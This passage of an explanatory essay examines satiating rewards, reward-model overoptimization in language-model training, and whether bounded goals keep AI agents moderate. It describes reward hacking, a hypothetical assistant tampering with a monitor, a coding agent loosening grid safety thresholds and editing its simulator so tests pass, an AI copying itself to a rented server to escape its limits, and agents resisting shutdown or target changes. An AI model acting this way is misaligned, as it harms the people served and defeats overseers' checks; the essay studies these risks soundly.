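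Smith and colleagues apply SFELLA to estimated totals, so despite their title, it is averse to unequal results but not to risk in the ordinary sense. A 1% chance of losing 10 gets the same penalty as a certain loss of 0.1, which is 0.105. Scoring each possible outcome before averaging would make the penalty 220.

Developers of chatbots face the same choice when they train on several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If they add up the rewards, enough helpfulness can always make up for some harm. *One Adapts to Any* gives each user different weights on a shared set of rewards, which changes how much helpfulness it takes to offset a given harm but doesn't by itself prevent the offset. A nonlinear rule could prevent it, but only if the developers apply it to each answer. If they apply it to averages over all answers, a chatbot could score well by giving dangerous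 help to half its users and refusing to help the rest.

Scoring each answer is also simpler, because standard training methods can use the combined score as a reward. A rule on averages amounts to a weighted sum whose weights developers have to recalculate as the averages move. For example, with squared deviation and set points of 5, average rewards of 4 and 2 give weights in the ratio of 1 to 3.

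### Weights that change by the hour

A person's needs change faster than most systems can retrain. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals cope by learning a separate value for each kind of reward and combining them only when they choose. Let $r_i$ be the reward of type $i$, such as food, and $\omega_i$ the current strength of that need. The learner updates its estimate $V_i$ of future reward of that type after each step from $s$ to $s'$, using the prediction error

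$$\delta_i=r_i(s)+\gamma V_i(s')-V_i(s)$$

and values a situation at

$$V(s)=\sum_i \omega_i V_i(s)$$

Suppose the fridge has a food value of 10 and the tap a water value of 8. With weights of 1 for food and 0.5 for water, the fridge is worth 10 and the tap 4. After a meal, the weight on food falls to 0.2, the fridge is worth 2, and the agent goes to the tap. A learner with one combined value per place would first have to learn that food had become less rewarding. If it corrected a tenth of its error on each visit, it would need 14 more trips to the fridge before it valued the tap more.

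Rats don't seem to need those trips, since they want salt when they are short of it, even before they have tasted it in that state. Millidge and colleagues describe an experiment in which salt-deprived rats went straight to a lever they had learned to associate with revoltingly salty water. The reward-bases model reproduces this switch because changing the weight on salt immediately changes the lever's value.

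Millidge and colleagues also looked for separate signals in the brain, using an older recording of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. Some neurons responded more to pictures that predicted banana, others to pictures that predicted juice. They call this test preliminary, which is fair because the data come from only one monkey.

In a simulated grid of 36 squares with three items, the model learned each item's value from 1,000 random steps. With equal weights, the three values added up to those of an ordinary learner, and changing the weights gave new values immediately. These new values are not guaranteed to be optimal, although Millidge and colleagues write that they are for any new weights. Each $V_i$ is the value expected if the agent keeps behaving as it did while learning, and new needs may call for different behaviour.

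A choice between two doors shows the problem. Behind door A, the agent can take either 10 units of food or 10 of water. Behind door B, it gets 6 of each. An agent that learned by choosing at random expects 5 units of food behind A and 6 behind B. When it is hungry but not thirsty, it therefore chooses B, although it could have taken 10 units of food behind A.

The weights also change as the agent eats, so an agent that plans a whole meal with its current weights makes the same mistake as the sandwich planner that treated hunger as constant.

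Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) go further in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* by dividing the agent into subagents, which each learn to satisfy one need and compete over each action. In simulations where agents had to keep several bodily variables steady, the divided agents did much better than standard agents that learned from one overall measure of success, in both stable and changing environments. Yoshida and colleagues interpret the result as a gain in efficiency in complex environments. The result is evidence about how to train agents, but it gives little indication of whether people are built this way.

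Competing learners can make the opposite mistake at the two doors. If each estimates values as though it will control every later step, the food learner and the water learner each assign 10 to door A. Their combined estimates are 20 for A and 12 for B, so the agent goes through A, where it can take either the food or the water but not both. The learners could instead base their estimates on what the whole agent will do, which gives the right answer here. But then a change in the weights changes the agent's later choices, and the estimates are unreliable until the learners update them.

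### What the data must supply

All these rules require a measure of each good, and most require many additional parameters. With ten needs, squared deviation requires ten set points and nine exchange rates, which specify how much a unit of shortage in one need counts against a unit in another. SFELLA requires ten zero points and ten scales. A thresholded order requires no exchange rates, but someone has to choose the order and nine thresholds. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* notes that people rarely know the weights for a weighted sum in advance and find them hard to justify. The nonlinear rules don't remove that difficulty.

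A value learner could try to infer the numbers from choices, but only those in which needs conflict. Choices made when food and water are both plentiful would not show how someone trades one against the other. Even when needs clearly conflict, different combinations of set points and exchange rates can explain the same choice. Suppose a person is indifferent between 4 units of food with 3 of water and 2 units of food with 4 of water. If both set points are 5, squared deviation implies that water counts 2.7 times as much as food. If the set point for food is 4 and the one for water is still 5, water counts 1.3 times as much. To tell which is right, the learner needs further choices or a separate measurement of where the person stops eating.

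A plain sum is too simple and a very flexible model may need impractical amounts of data, so Smith and colleagues recommend that designers fix the general shape of the rule for combining needs, such as steep penalties for losses, and learn the numbers. The scales could come from people directly, from value learning or from another algorithm.

One suggested option is to divide each objective by its typical distance from zero. This is convenient, but it makes the trade-offs between needs depend on how much each one happens to vary. If someone's water level usually varies by a tenth of a litre and their time with friends by five hours, the rule treats those two amounts as equally important.

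More data would not settle every set point or exchange rate. An experimenter can find the set point for water by measuring how much someone drinks before they stop. For company, the set point might be the amount a person seeks out, the amount they say is enough or the amount that keeps them healthiest, and these may differ. As for exchange rates, two friends could agree on exactly how tired and how lonely a student is and still disagree about whether she should go to bed or to the party. Whoever sets the exchange rate between sleep and company decides that question for her.

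## Satiating rewards and the overoptimization of a learned reward

Some of the set points and exchange rates in a learned reward will be wrong, whoever supplies them. These errors may do little harm when an assistant only chooses between soup and a sandwich, but an assistant that searches thousands of plans for the highest predicted reward is likely to find one that the reward model overrates. *Overoptimization* means optimizing a learned reward so far that the score rises while the true value falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

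Chatbot developers run into this regularly. Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models with human feedback, describes runs in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Long, confident answers score well without being more helpful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model exploited this.

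A satiating reward may protect against overoptimization, since it gives a system no reason to go past the set point. Whether it does depends on why the true value falls and where the set point is.

### Where the true value peaks

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true value of a model's answers, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

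They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which says how far the system's behaviour has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score follows

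$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the peak comes at a divergence of 6.25, and at 25 nothing remains of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

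Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

Some errors in a learned reward never cause true value to decline as the proxy is optimized. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then raises true value, though by less than it raises the scores. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true value on average. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can't explain the falling curve, so either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy has other kinds of error. If a reward has only this kind of noise, making it satiate at a set point below the true optimum loses true value without preventing any decline.

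Later work found the same curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

How far one can usefully push also depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. Their mathematical model predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

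$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. A small $K$ wastes some of what the reward model has learned, while a $K$ well above $\ln M$ adds risk without adding value. For the smallest proxies, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the formula is right, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the limit by less than 3%.

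In the mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, the true value can level off without ever falling. The proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so it gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, leaving nothing for further optimization to exploit. Real reward models extrapolate, and they can give very high scores to answers unlike any in their training data. Much of the danger therefore comes from overconfident extrapolation, which a developer could also reduce by improving the reward model.

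The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports a proof that, in many cases, optimizing a proxy at answer time inevitably degrades performance. It also describes experiments in which models that had learned to exploit rewards went on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage.

### The case for stopping at a set point

The argument that satiation prevents overoptimization has four steps:

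1. Near ordinary conditions, a learned reward agrees fairly well with what people want, because its training data come from those conditions.
2. Strong optimization of a reward that always rises takes a system far from those conditions, where the reward and the true value come apart.
3. If the reward satiates, each success makes more of the same worth less, and past the set point it has a cost. The system turns to other goals.
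4. The system therefore stops before the reward and the true value have come far apart, and its errors stay small.

Eating is the usual example. Food is good for an animal's health only up to a point, so an animal with a constant reward for eating would harm itself once it had a large surplus. Appetite normally prevents this. Thirst is even more reliable, since people rarely drink enough water to hurt themselves. But appetite works less well when food is rich, tasty and always available, because the stopping point evolved under other conditions.

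Obesity shows the weakness of the fourth step. Satiation stops the system at the set point, but it doesn't guarantee that the system reaches the set point before the reward diverges from the true value. Someone has to choose a set point low enough to ensure this, or a learner has to find one.

A small example shows what a roughly correct set point can achieve. Suppose an assistant can fill up to $B$ hours of someone's week with $x$ hours of company and $y$ hours of exercise. Ten hours of each would suit the person best, and the true value is

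$$V=-(x-10)^2-(y-10)^2$$

A reward model trained only on people who have too little of both goods learns that more of either is better, and it gives company slightly more weight. Its reward is $1.1x+y$, where $x$ is company, so an assistant that maximizes it spends every available hour on company.

With no hours to fill, the true value is −200. With ten hours it rises to −100, because the person gets the company they were missing. It falls back to −200 with twenty hours and to −8,200 with a hundred. Meanwhile, the learned reward climbs steadily from 0 to 110.

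Now suppose the learner uses a satiating reward, $-(x-12)^2-(y-10)^2$, with a set point for company that is two hours too high. The table also includes a reward with diminishing returns but no set point.

| Learned reward | Hours chosen at $B=20$ | True value | Hours chosen at $B=100$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1x+y$ | 20 and 0 | −200 | 100 and 0 | −8,200 |
| $1.1\sqrt x+\sqrt y$ | 10.95 and 9.05 | −1.8 | 54.8 and 45.2 | −3,245 |
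| $-(x-12)^2-(y-10)^2$ | 11 and 9 | −2 | 12 and 10 | −4 |

Diminishing returns work as well as a set point when there are only twenty hours to divide, because the person needs all of them. If there are a hundred hours, only the set point leaves most of the week unassigned.

The satiating reward still leaves some error. With a large enough budget, its loss is the square of the mistake in the set point, however many more hours the assistant controls. A set point of 12 gives a loss of 4, while a set point of 60 gives a loss of 2,500. Without satiation, the loss would grow with the assistant's power, so a fixed loss is a real advantage if the set point is roughly right.

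### When the want does not satiate

The example favours satiation because the true value has a peak too. Suppose instead that the true value is $x+y$, as it might be if $x$ and $y$ were thousands of dollars in two savings accounts. With a budget of 100, an assistant with the satiating reward stops at 22, while one with the linear reward collects all 100, even though it slightly overrates one of the accounts.

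A designer who doesn't know which case holds can compare the two risks if both cases measure value in the same units. With a budget of 100, the satiating reward has the higher expected value if there is more than about a 1% chance that the want has the peak described above. This threshold depends almost entirely on how bad a surplus is. If extra hours did no harm, so that only shortages counted, the linear reward would score −100 in the peaked case, and the satiating reward would be better only if the chance of a peak were above 44%.

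With a budget of 20, the satiating reward loses nothing in the other case, because the assistant still uses all 20 units. Assuming satiation causes a loss only once a system can provide more than the assumed set points.

On the evidence so far, more money keeps adding some happiness, with no known limit. A set point for savings would therefore probably deprive people of some happiness to prevent a harm that may not exist. A set point for food or hours of company is easier to defend, because too much of either does harm. Nobody would want an assistant to stop improving a child's safety at 22% of what it could achieve, unless further improvements began to take something else away from the child.

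### A healthy reading and a hungry person

In the calendar example, the satiating reward depends on the right quantities and has only one number wrong. But an assistant usually has access only to measurements of what matters. A bounded target on a measurement removes the incentive to push the reading past the target, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from changing the reading directly.

Suppose a person wears an energy monitor with a target of 10, and it correctly shows 4. The assistant's reward is the fall in the squared distance between the reading and the target, minus a penalty for effort. Cooking dinner brings the reading to 10 with an effort penalty of 3, for a total of $36-3=33$. Recalibrating the monitor to add six units to every reading has a penalty of only 1, for a total of $36-1=35$, so the assistant recalibrates the monitor and leaves the person hungry.

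With an unbounded reward, the assistant would have a reason to push the reading as high as the monitor allows. The bounded target makes the tampering milder, but it doesn't help the person any more, and it may make the problem harder to notice. The person would realize something was wrong if the monitor showed 900, but 10 is what it would show after a good dinner. Animals can have a related problem. For example, running through a soft tunnel made isolated mice less eager for company, even though they were still alone.

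*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Loosening the thresholds would also have met a target of no more than two outages a month.

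Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about rewards that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a very capable agent can reach a chosen level of safety only if its reward contains at least

$$\frac{D}{p}$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. $D$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If $p$ is one in a million and $D$ is 2 bits, the reward must contain 2 million bits, which is only a quarter of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because outcomes in their grid example are long histories of observations, and each is very unlikely to be attainable.

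The theorem also applies to satiating rewards. An outcome can be a complete history, including everything the person ate and how hungry they were, and a reward with set points is a function of such histories. The assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent is more doubtful, because it implies that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a slightly longer one. An extension lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Real reward models generalize much more than that, though not always correctly.

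In this model, limiting how far the agent can move from a harmless default helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some reward with very little information can then improve on the default. A set point, by contrast, limits how much of something the agent has reason to produce, but doesn't rule out producing it in an unusual way.

### Caps on the rewards of language models

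Developers of language models have tested several kinds of caps, thresholds and saturating rewards. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave each reward its own threshold. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for wording close to a reference reply and another for having the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They use the term *proxy point* for the reward value at which the evaluation score starts to fall.

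The two rewards are correlated, so the best combination of them was not at the proxy points found for each one separately. A developer therefore can't safely find each proxy point on its own and then use them together.

To train up to the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights on the rewards change:

$$L=v_0+\sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the expected total of reward $i$, $\theta_i$ is its threshold and $\mu_i$ is its weight. In some versions, $v_0$ rewards staying close to the original model. A reward's weight rises while the reward is below its threshold and falls once the reward is above it.

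How closely this resembles a set point depends on whether the threshold is a minimum or an exact target. If it is a minimum, the weight can't fall below zero. At zero, the reward stops counting, but it can still drift upwards while the system pursues the others. If the reward must equal its threshold, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes an excessive score back down, much as a drive responds to too much food.

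The team reports that the thresholds improved evaluation performance. But finding them requires access to the true objective or a substitute for it, and the team used an average of other automatic measures of text quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and uses a gold model to find the proxy point.

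Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound the reward for each answer without looking for a threshold. Their method, Preference as Reward or PAR, compares the score $r$ of an answer with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference, so the reward never exceeds 1, however high the score goes.

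They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates after adjusting for length:

| Reward in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
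| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped reward may have failed because its ceiling rises with the running average of the model's scores, like a set point that goes up whenever someone gets more. But the rescaled reward also used running values and did well, so the moving ceiling can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, simple fixed ceilings reduced overoptimization.

PAR also held up better in a second pass through the data, while the win rate of the rescaled reward declined. Its best checkpoint was not much better than the best one without it, so its main benefit was keeping performance near the peak for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a good time. With Llama3.1-8B and the GRPO algorithm, the win rate under the raw score fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base and GRPO, the raw score did slightly better than PAR, at about 84% against 81%.

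Part of PAR's benefit seems to come from numerical stability, which has little to do with satiation. Some training algorithms use a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. PAR helped algorithms with a critic more than it helped GRPO, which has none.

PAR has no set point either, only diminishing returns. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference scores matched outside judgments of quality up to about 0.8, and became less reliable above that. At 0.8, the PAR curve is still 64% as steep as it is at the start, so training still substantially rewards the language model for raising its score further.

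Flattening the reward can weaken the incentive to be helpful. Suppose a useful explanation adds 1.5 to an answer's score and an unnecessary apology adds 2, as it might with the reward model that favors apologies. Adding the explanation to a reference answer raises the PAR reward from 0.50 to 0.82. If the answer already contains the apology, adding the explanation raises it only from 0.88 to 0.97. The bound limits the gain from repeated apologies, but a single apology also reduces the gain from a good explanation from 0.32 to 0.09.

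### Good enough at the time of answering

A developer can also apply thresholds without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or looking for an option that is good enough. Its method, SITAlign, adjusts the probability of each next word to maximize one reward while keeping the expected value of other rewards above chosen minimums.

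The researchers first checked whether a harmlessness score has a useful "good enough" level. They generated 20 answers to each test prompt, grouped them by scores from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. More than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 were harmless. They then maximized helpfulness while enforcing minimums of this kind, and compared this with maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards. Their method beat the weighted sum by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful as the baseline's. The weighted sum did better on harmlessness, as one would expect, because it kept pushing that score up.

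The result supports not maximizing everything at once, but it is not evidence that satisficing prevents overoptimization, which the researchers leave to future work. Once the harmlessness reward reaches the required minimum, there is no reason to push it further, but helpfulness has no ceiling, only a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A threshold that allows up to one harmful answer in ten may also be far too low for some uses.

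More recent methods limit different quantities. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) again treats thresholds as minimum requirements on secondary rewards. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to separate a learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects exploitable flaws. One of its methods caps the second part with a penalty that grows when the flaws contribute too much and relaxes when they don't. The researchers compare this penalty to a thermostat. It does use negative feedback, but it regulates the model's exploitation of errors, and less of that is always better.

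The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaping a reward can't protect it from overly aggressive optimization, and that optimizing less aggressively doesn't fix an unreliable reward. It recommends combining bounded rewards with limits on how far the model moves from a trusted starting point. The sensor example gives a similar reason to use both. With only a bounded reward, the assistant could still meet its target in a bad way.

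### A reliable score and a satisfied person

These methods set their limits where a reward model stops being reliable or where a developer decides a score is good enough. None of them sets a limit by finding where a human need is met. In the experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues, the evaluation score fell past the proxy point because the learned rewards had stopped tracking quality, not because the people in the conversations had had enough good replies.

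More data would raise such a limit. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a developer with 300,000 comparisons can usefully optimize further than one with 600. The amount of lunch that fills a person up doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. A perfect reward model would need no cap for unreliability, but it would still have to represent that people get full.

The caps also do not depend on what a person has already received. PAR gives a good answer the same reward whether it is the first of the day or the hundredth. Under a drive model, the reward for a sandwich falls after lunch and recovers by evening. Evidence that caps improve chatbots therefore does not support the homeostatic model of human wants. Even a want that never satiates may need a cap if the reward model is unreliable at high levels.

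An assistant may need both limits for the same want. Suppose someone's set point for company is ten hours a week, but the reward model has learned almost entirely from people who had less than seven. The assistant should arrange about seven hours and then ask whether the person would like more. With better data it could safely arrange up to ten without asking, but no amount of data would justify fifteen.

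## Whether bounded goals make an AI agent moderate

Those limits on company concern the wants of the person an assistant serves. The other proposal, the homeostatic agent, gives the AI system's own goals set points, such as a target number of paperclips to make. Suppose its designers choose every target well and the agent measures everything correctly, which rules out errors in a learned reward. Would it stop once it met its targets?

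### The case for goals that an agent can meet

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) argues that bounded goals would mostly make an AI agent moderate. He proposes giving an agent several goals, each with a target or a range that counts as good enough. His simplest reward function penalizes squared deviation from each target, as in the earlier example of food and water, with a weight for each goal.

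He expects four benefits from this, the first of which is balance. Suppose an agent is ten paperclips short of its target and three units behind on tidying the workshop, with equal weights. The next paperclip is worth 19 and the next unit of tidying only 5, so it makes paperclips. After seven of them, it is three short on both goals and starts alternating between them.

Second, the agent stays idle once every goal is within its range, because it has nothing left to do. Pihlakas points out that this is stricter than pursuing a goal only mildly, because if the target is ten paperclips, an eleventh would lower the reward. Third, an agent can gain only so much from making up a shortfall of ten paperclips, so it has little reason to choose an extreme plan, and any harm it does cause is less likely to be on the scale of a country.

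The fourth benefit, less resistance to interruption, is the most doubtful, because many targets need upkeep. Pihlakas expects that an agent that has met its targets will have no strong reason to object to being switched off, unlike one that wants as many paperclips as possible. But suppose a bin should hold 100 paperclips and loses one a day. An agent that replaces the missing clip every evening is never more than one clip short, so its total squared deviation over ten days is 10. If people switch it off for those ten days, the total is 385, so it has a reason to stay on.

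The agent also has a reason to protect its targets. If its operators plan to lower the target to 50, the agent's present formula assigns a penalty of 2,500 to the bin they want. Pihlakas suggests building the agent to assume that its targets may change, which makes planning far ahead mostly pointless. He would also give it goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators. These measures might well work, but they would work by shortening the agent's plans and adding the right goals, and an agent could have a set point without either.

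Pihlakas himself lists further problems. An agent that kept food and drink in perfect balance would spend all its time running between them, so it has to tolerate some imbalance for a while. A goal that it can barely advance may also dominate its decisions. If one goal is stuck 100 units from its target and another is 5 away, a unit of progress on the first is worth 22 times as much, so someone has to tell the agent when to give up. He argues that even safety goals need a limit, because otherwise an agent might use up all its resources checking that it had never caused harm.

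### A lazy agent and its tireless copy

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry about checking and guarding in a comment on the post. He imagines an AI that wants only to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It is also lazy, finding every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It could make the count slightly more secure by building a fortress around the bin, but it leaves the bin alone because that would be a lot of work.

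However, a lazy AI could also, with little effort, rent a server, copy its own code and trained model onto it, and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy then keeps working to raise the probability that the bin holds the right number, from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond. Byrnes compares this to someone who can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job and takes Adderall so that they can pay off their debts.

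The target in this story is bounded, but the agent can always be a little more certain of meeting it. Suppose the bin holds exactly the target number of clips today, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will take ten. The expected squared deviation is then $0.01\times10^2=1$. If building a wall would remove the risk but carries an effort penalty of 5, the agent doesn't build it. If launching a copy that builds the wall carries a penalty of only 0.1, launching it lowers the agent's total expected penalty by 0.9.

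Byrnes adds that having other goals wouldn't change this. An agent with many goals may neglect the bin because it has better uses for its time, but if it makes a copy of itself, the copy can build the fortress while the agent pursues its other goals.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen and offers several replies. One is that running the copy has a cost. That is surely true, and in the example the agent would not launch the copy if the cost were above 1. But the cost could fall, or the risk to the bin could rise, and the agent would then launch the copy.

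Pihlakas's deeper reply is that the main agent should be responsible for whatever a subagent does. If the agent's reward counts the copy's effort as the agent's own, it deducts 5.1 for the wall instead of 0.1, and the agent leaves the bin alone. This closes the gap that Byrnes found, as long as the rule is part of the agent's goals. But Pihlakas partly has legal liability in mind, which would restrain only an agent that people can catch and penalize. A designer would also have to define what counts as the agent's doing, such as whether it includes persuading a person to build the wall.

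Another of his replies is that no powerful agent should have a single goal. If the agent also wants to keep its stock of steel at a target, a wall that takes four units from that stock adds a penalty of 16, so neither the agent nor a copy with the same goals would build it. Byrnes's copy loses only its laziness, so it would keep any other goals the original had. But these goals protect only what they cover. For example, an agent with no target for the meadow behind the workshop could still build the fortress there.

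Pihlakas adds that a properly built subagent would itself see that building more wall brings diminishing returns. But this doesn't explain why the agent would choose to build the kind of subagent people would like.

He also questions whether anyone needs the bin to stay at 100. The customer may collect the clips, which ends the task and removes most of the agent's reason to guard them. But this replaces the homeostatic goal with a task that ends, which is a different and perhaps safer kind of bounded goal.

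Finally, Pihlakas considers homeostasis necessary for safety but not sufficient. He thereby accepts Byrnes's objection and defends a weaker claim, which he describes as an intuition. It isn't obvious that homeostasis is necessary either, since designers could instead restrain an agent by limiting which actions it may take, or by having a person approve its larger plans. Another commenter on the post thought that homeostatic design suited agents that have about human intelligence and speed and can't make many copies of themselves, and the replies do seem strongest for agents of that kind.

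Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the broader assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. An agent might hold back, for example, if it couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals. The agent has less reason for that doubt in Byrnes's case than in most, because the copy runs the same model with one block of code removed.

### How sure is sure enough?

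None of Pihlakas's replies fully addresses the premise that more certainty is always worth something. Widening the target range doesn't remove the reason to want more certainty. If any number of clips from 90 to 110 will do, an agent with 100 can lose ten without harm, but there may still be a small chance that it loses all of them.

In *faul_sname's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer faul_sname argues that a homeostatic agent may betray you, but mainly when it is thirsty and you stand between it and water, so you can see the danger coming. A critic replied that if these agents also try to make future imbalance less likely, they are maximizers in disguise, and if they don't, they probably won't be very capable.

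faul_sname replied that an agent can reduce a predicted imbalance when it is above some threshold without trying to minimize it. In the paperclip example, an agent could act only when the expected squared deviation is above 2. The risk of theft contributes 1, so it builds no wall and launches no copy. This does answer the certainty premise, because the agent now has a level of risk that counts as enough.

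The critic also doubted that ordinary training, as opposed to careful design, would produce a capable agent with such modest aims. And a threshold doesn't determine which action the agent chooses when it has to act. Suppose thefts become more common and the expected deviation rises to 3. A padlock would reduce it to 1, and a tireless copy would reduce it to almost zero. Both meet the threshold, so the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer the padlock.

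### Satisficing and power

In formal work on power-seeking, an agent seeks power by staying in operation and keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues showed that, in environments the agent can fully observe, most reward functions have an optimal policy that does this. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to many agents that don't optimize. They proved that a decision rule tends towards power if it is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

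Satisficing is retargetable. For example, suppose an agent can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and three others if it stays on. Two of the four are good enough, and the agent picks between those two at random. In three of the six possible pairs, both outcomes require staying on, so the agent always stays on. In the other three, only one does, so it stays on half the time. Averaged over the six pairs, it stays on 75% of the time.

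A maximizer with one favourite outcome would also stay on 75% of the time, because three of the four possible favourites require it. If the standard is lowered so that three outcomes are good enough, the average is still 75%. The agent stays on because it can reach most outcomes only by doing so, and making it easier to satisfy doesn't change that.

These results are averages over possible goals, and designers don't draw a goal at random, so they don't directly give the probability that a particular trained system will seek power. Estimating that probability would require knowing which goals training tends to produce. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon pose an existential risk.

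The random choice in the example also matters. Pihlakas's agent is supposed to rest when it can, so suppose the agent accepts being switched off whenever that is good enough. It then stays on in only half of the cases with two acceptable outcomes, and in only a quarter with three. So an easily met standard does make an agent more moderate, provided the agent also has a harmless default and prefers it to every other acceptable plan, a preference that set points don't supply on their own. In the theft example, the corresponding rule would be to choose the acceptable plan that changes the least, which favours the padlock.

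### Grid worlds with food and drink

All these arguments assume that the agent pursues its targets competently. Pihlakas tested whether agents can do that in the grid-world benchmarks from the first section. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid and has internal levels of food and, in some versions, drink. It loses points when a level is too low or too high. Other versions add predators, a second agent that needs the same food, or gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit.

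Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network, for about a million steps per trial. He also tested GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and compared all of them with an agent that moves at random and one that follows handwritten rules. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

| Benchmark | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
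|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a target | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink with targets | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, with gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |

The best learners mastered eating without limit, but did about as badly as random movement once there was a target amount of food. The handwritten rules show that the task is possible. Giving an agent a bounded reward therefore doesn't ensure that it learns to stay within the bounds.

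But the agents may well have starved, so their scores don't show that they were greedy. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with food alone and exactly twice that when drink was added. One of the trained algorithms, working in a fixed layout, got the same two scores. An agent that never ate or drank would score the same in any layout, which would explain the match. Pihlakas also ran the language model only once per benchmark because of the cost.

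He plans a version in which the agent can create subagents, some aligned and some runaway optimizers, and must learn to create only the aligned ones. This would test whether the agent can tell the two kinds apart. Byrnes's agent could tell them apart but would launch the runaway one anyway because it was more useful.

### BioBlue

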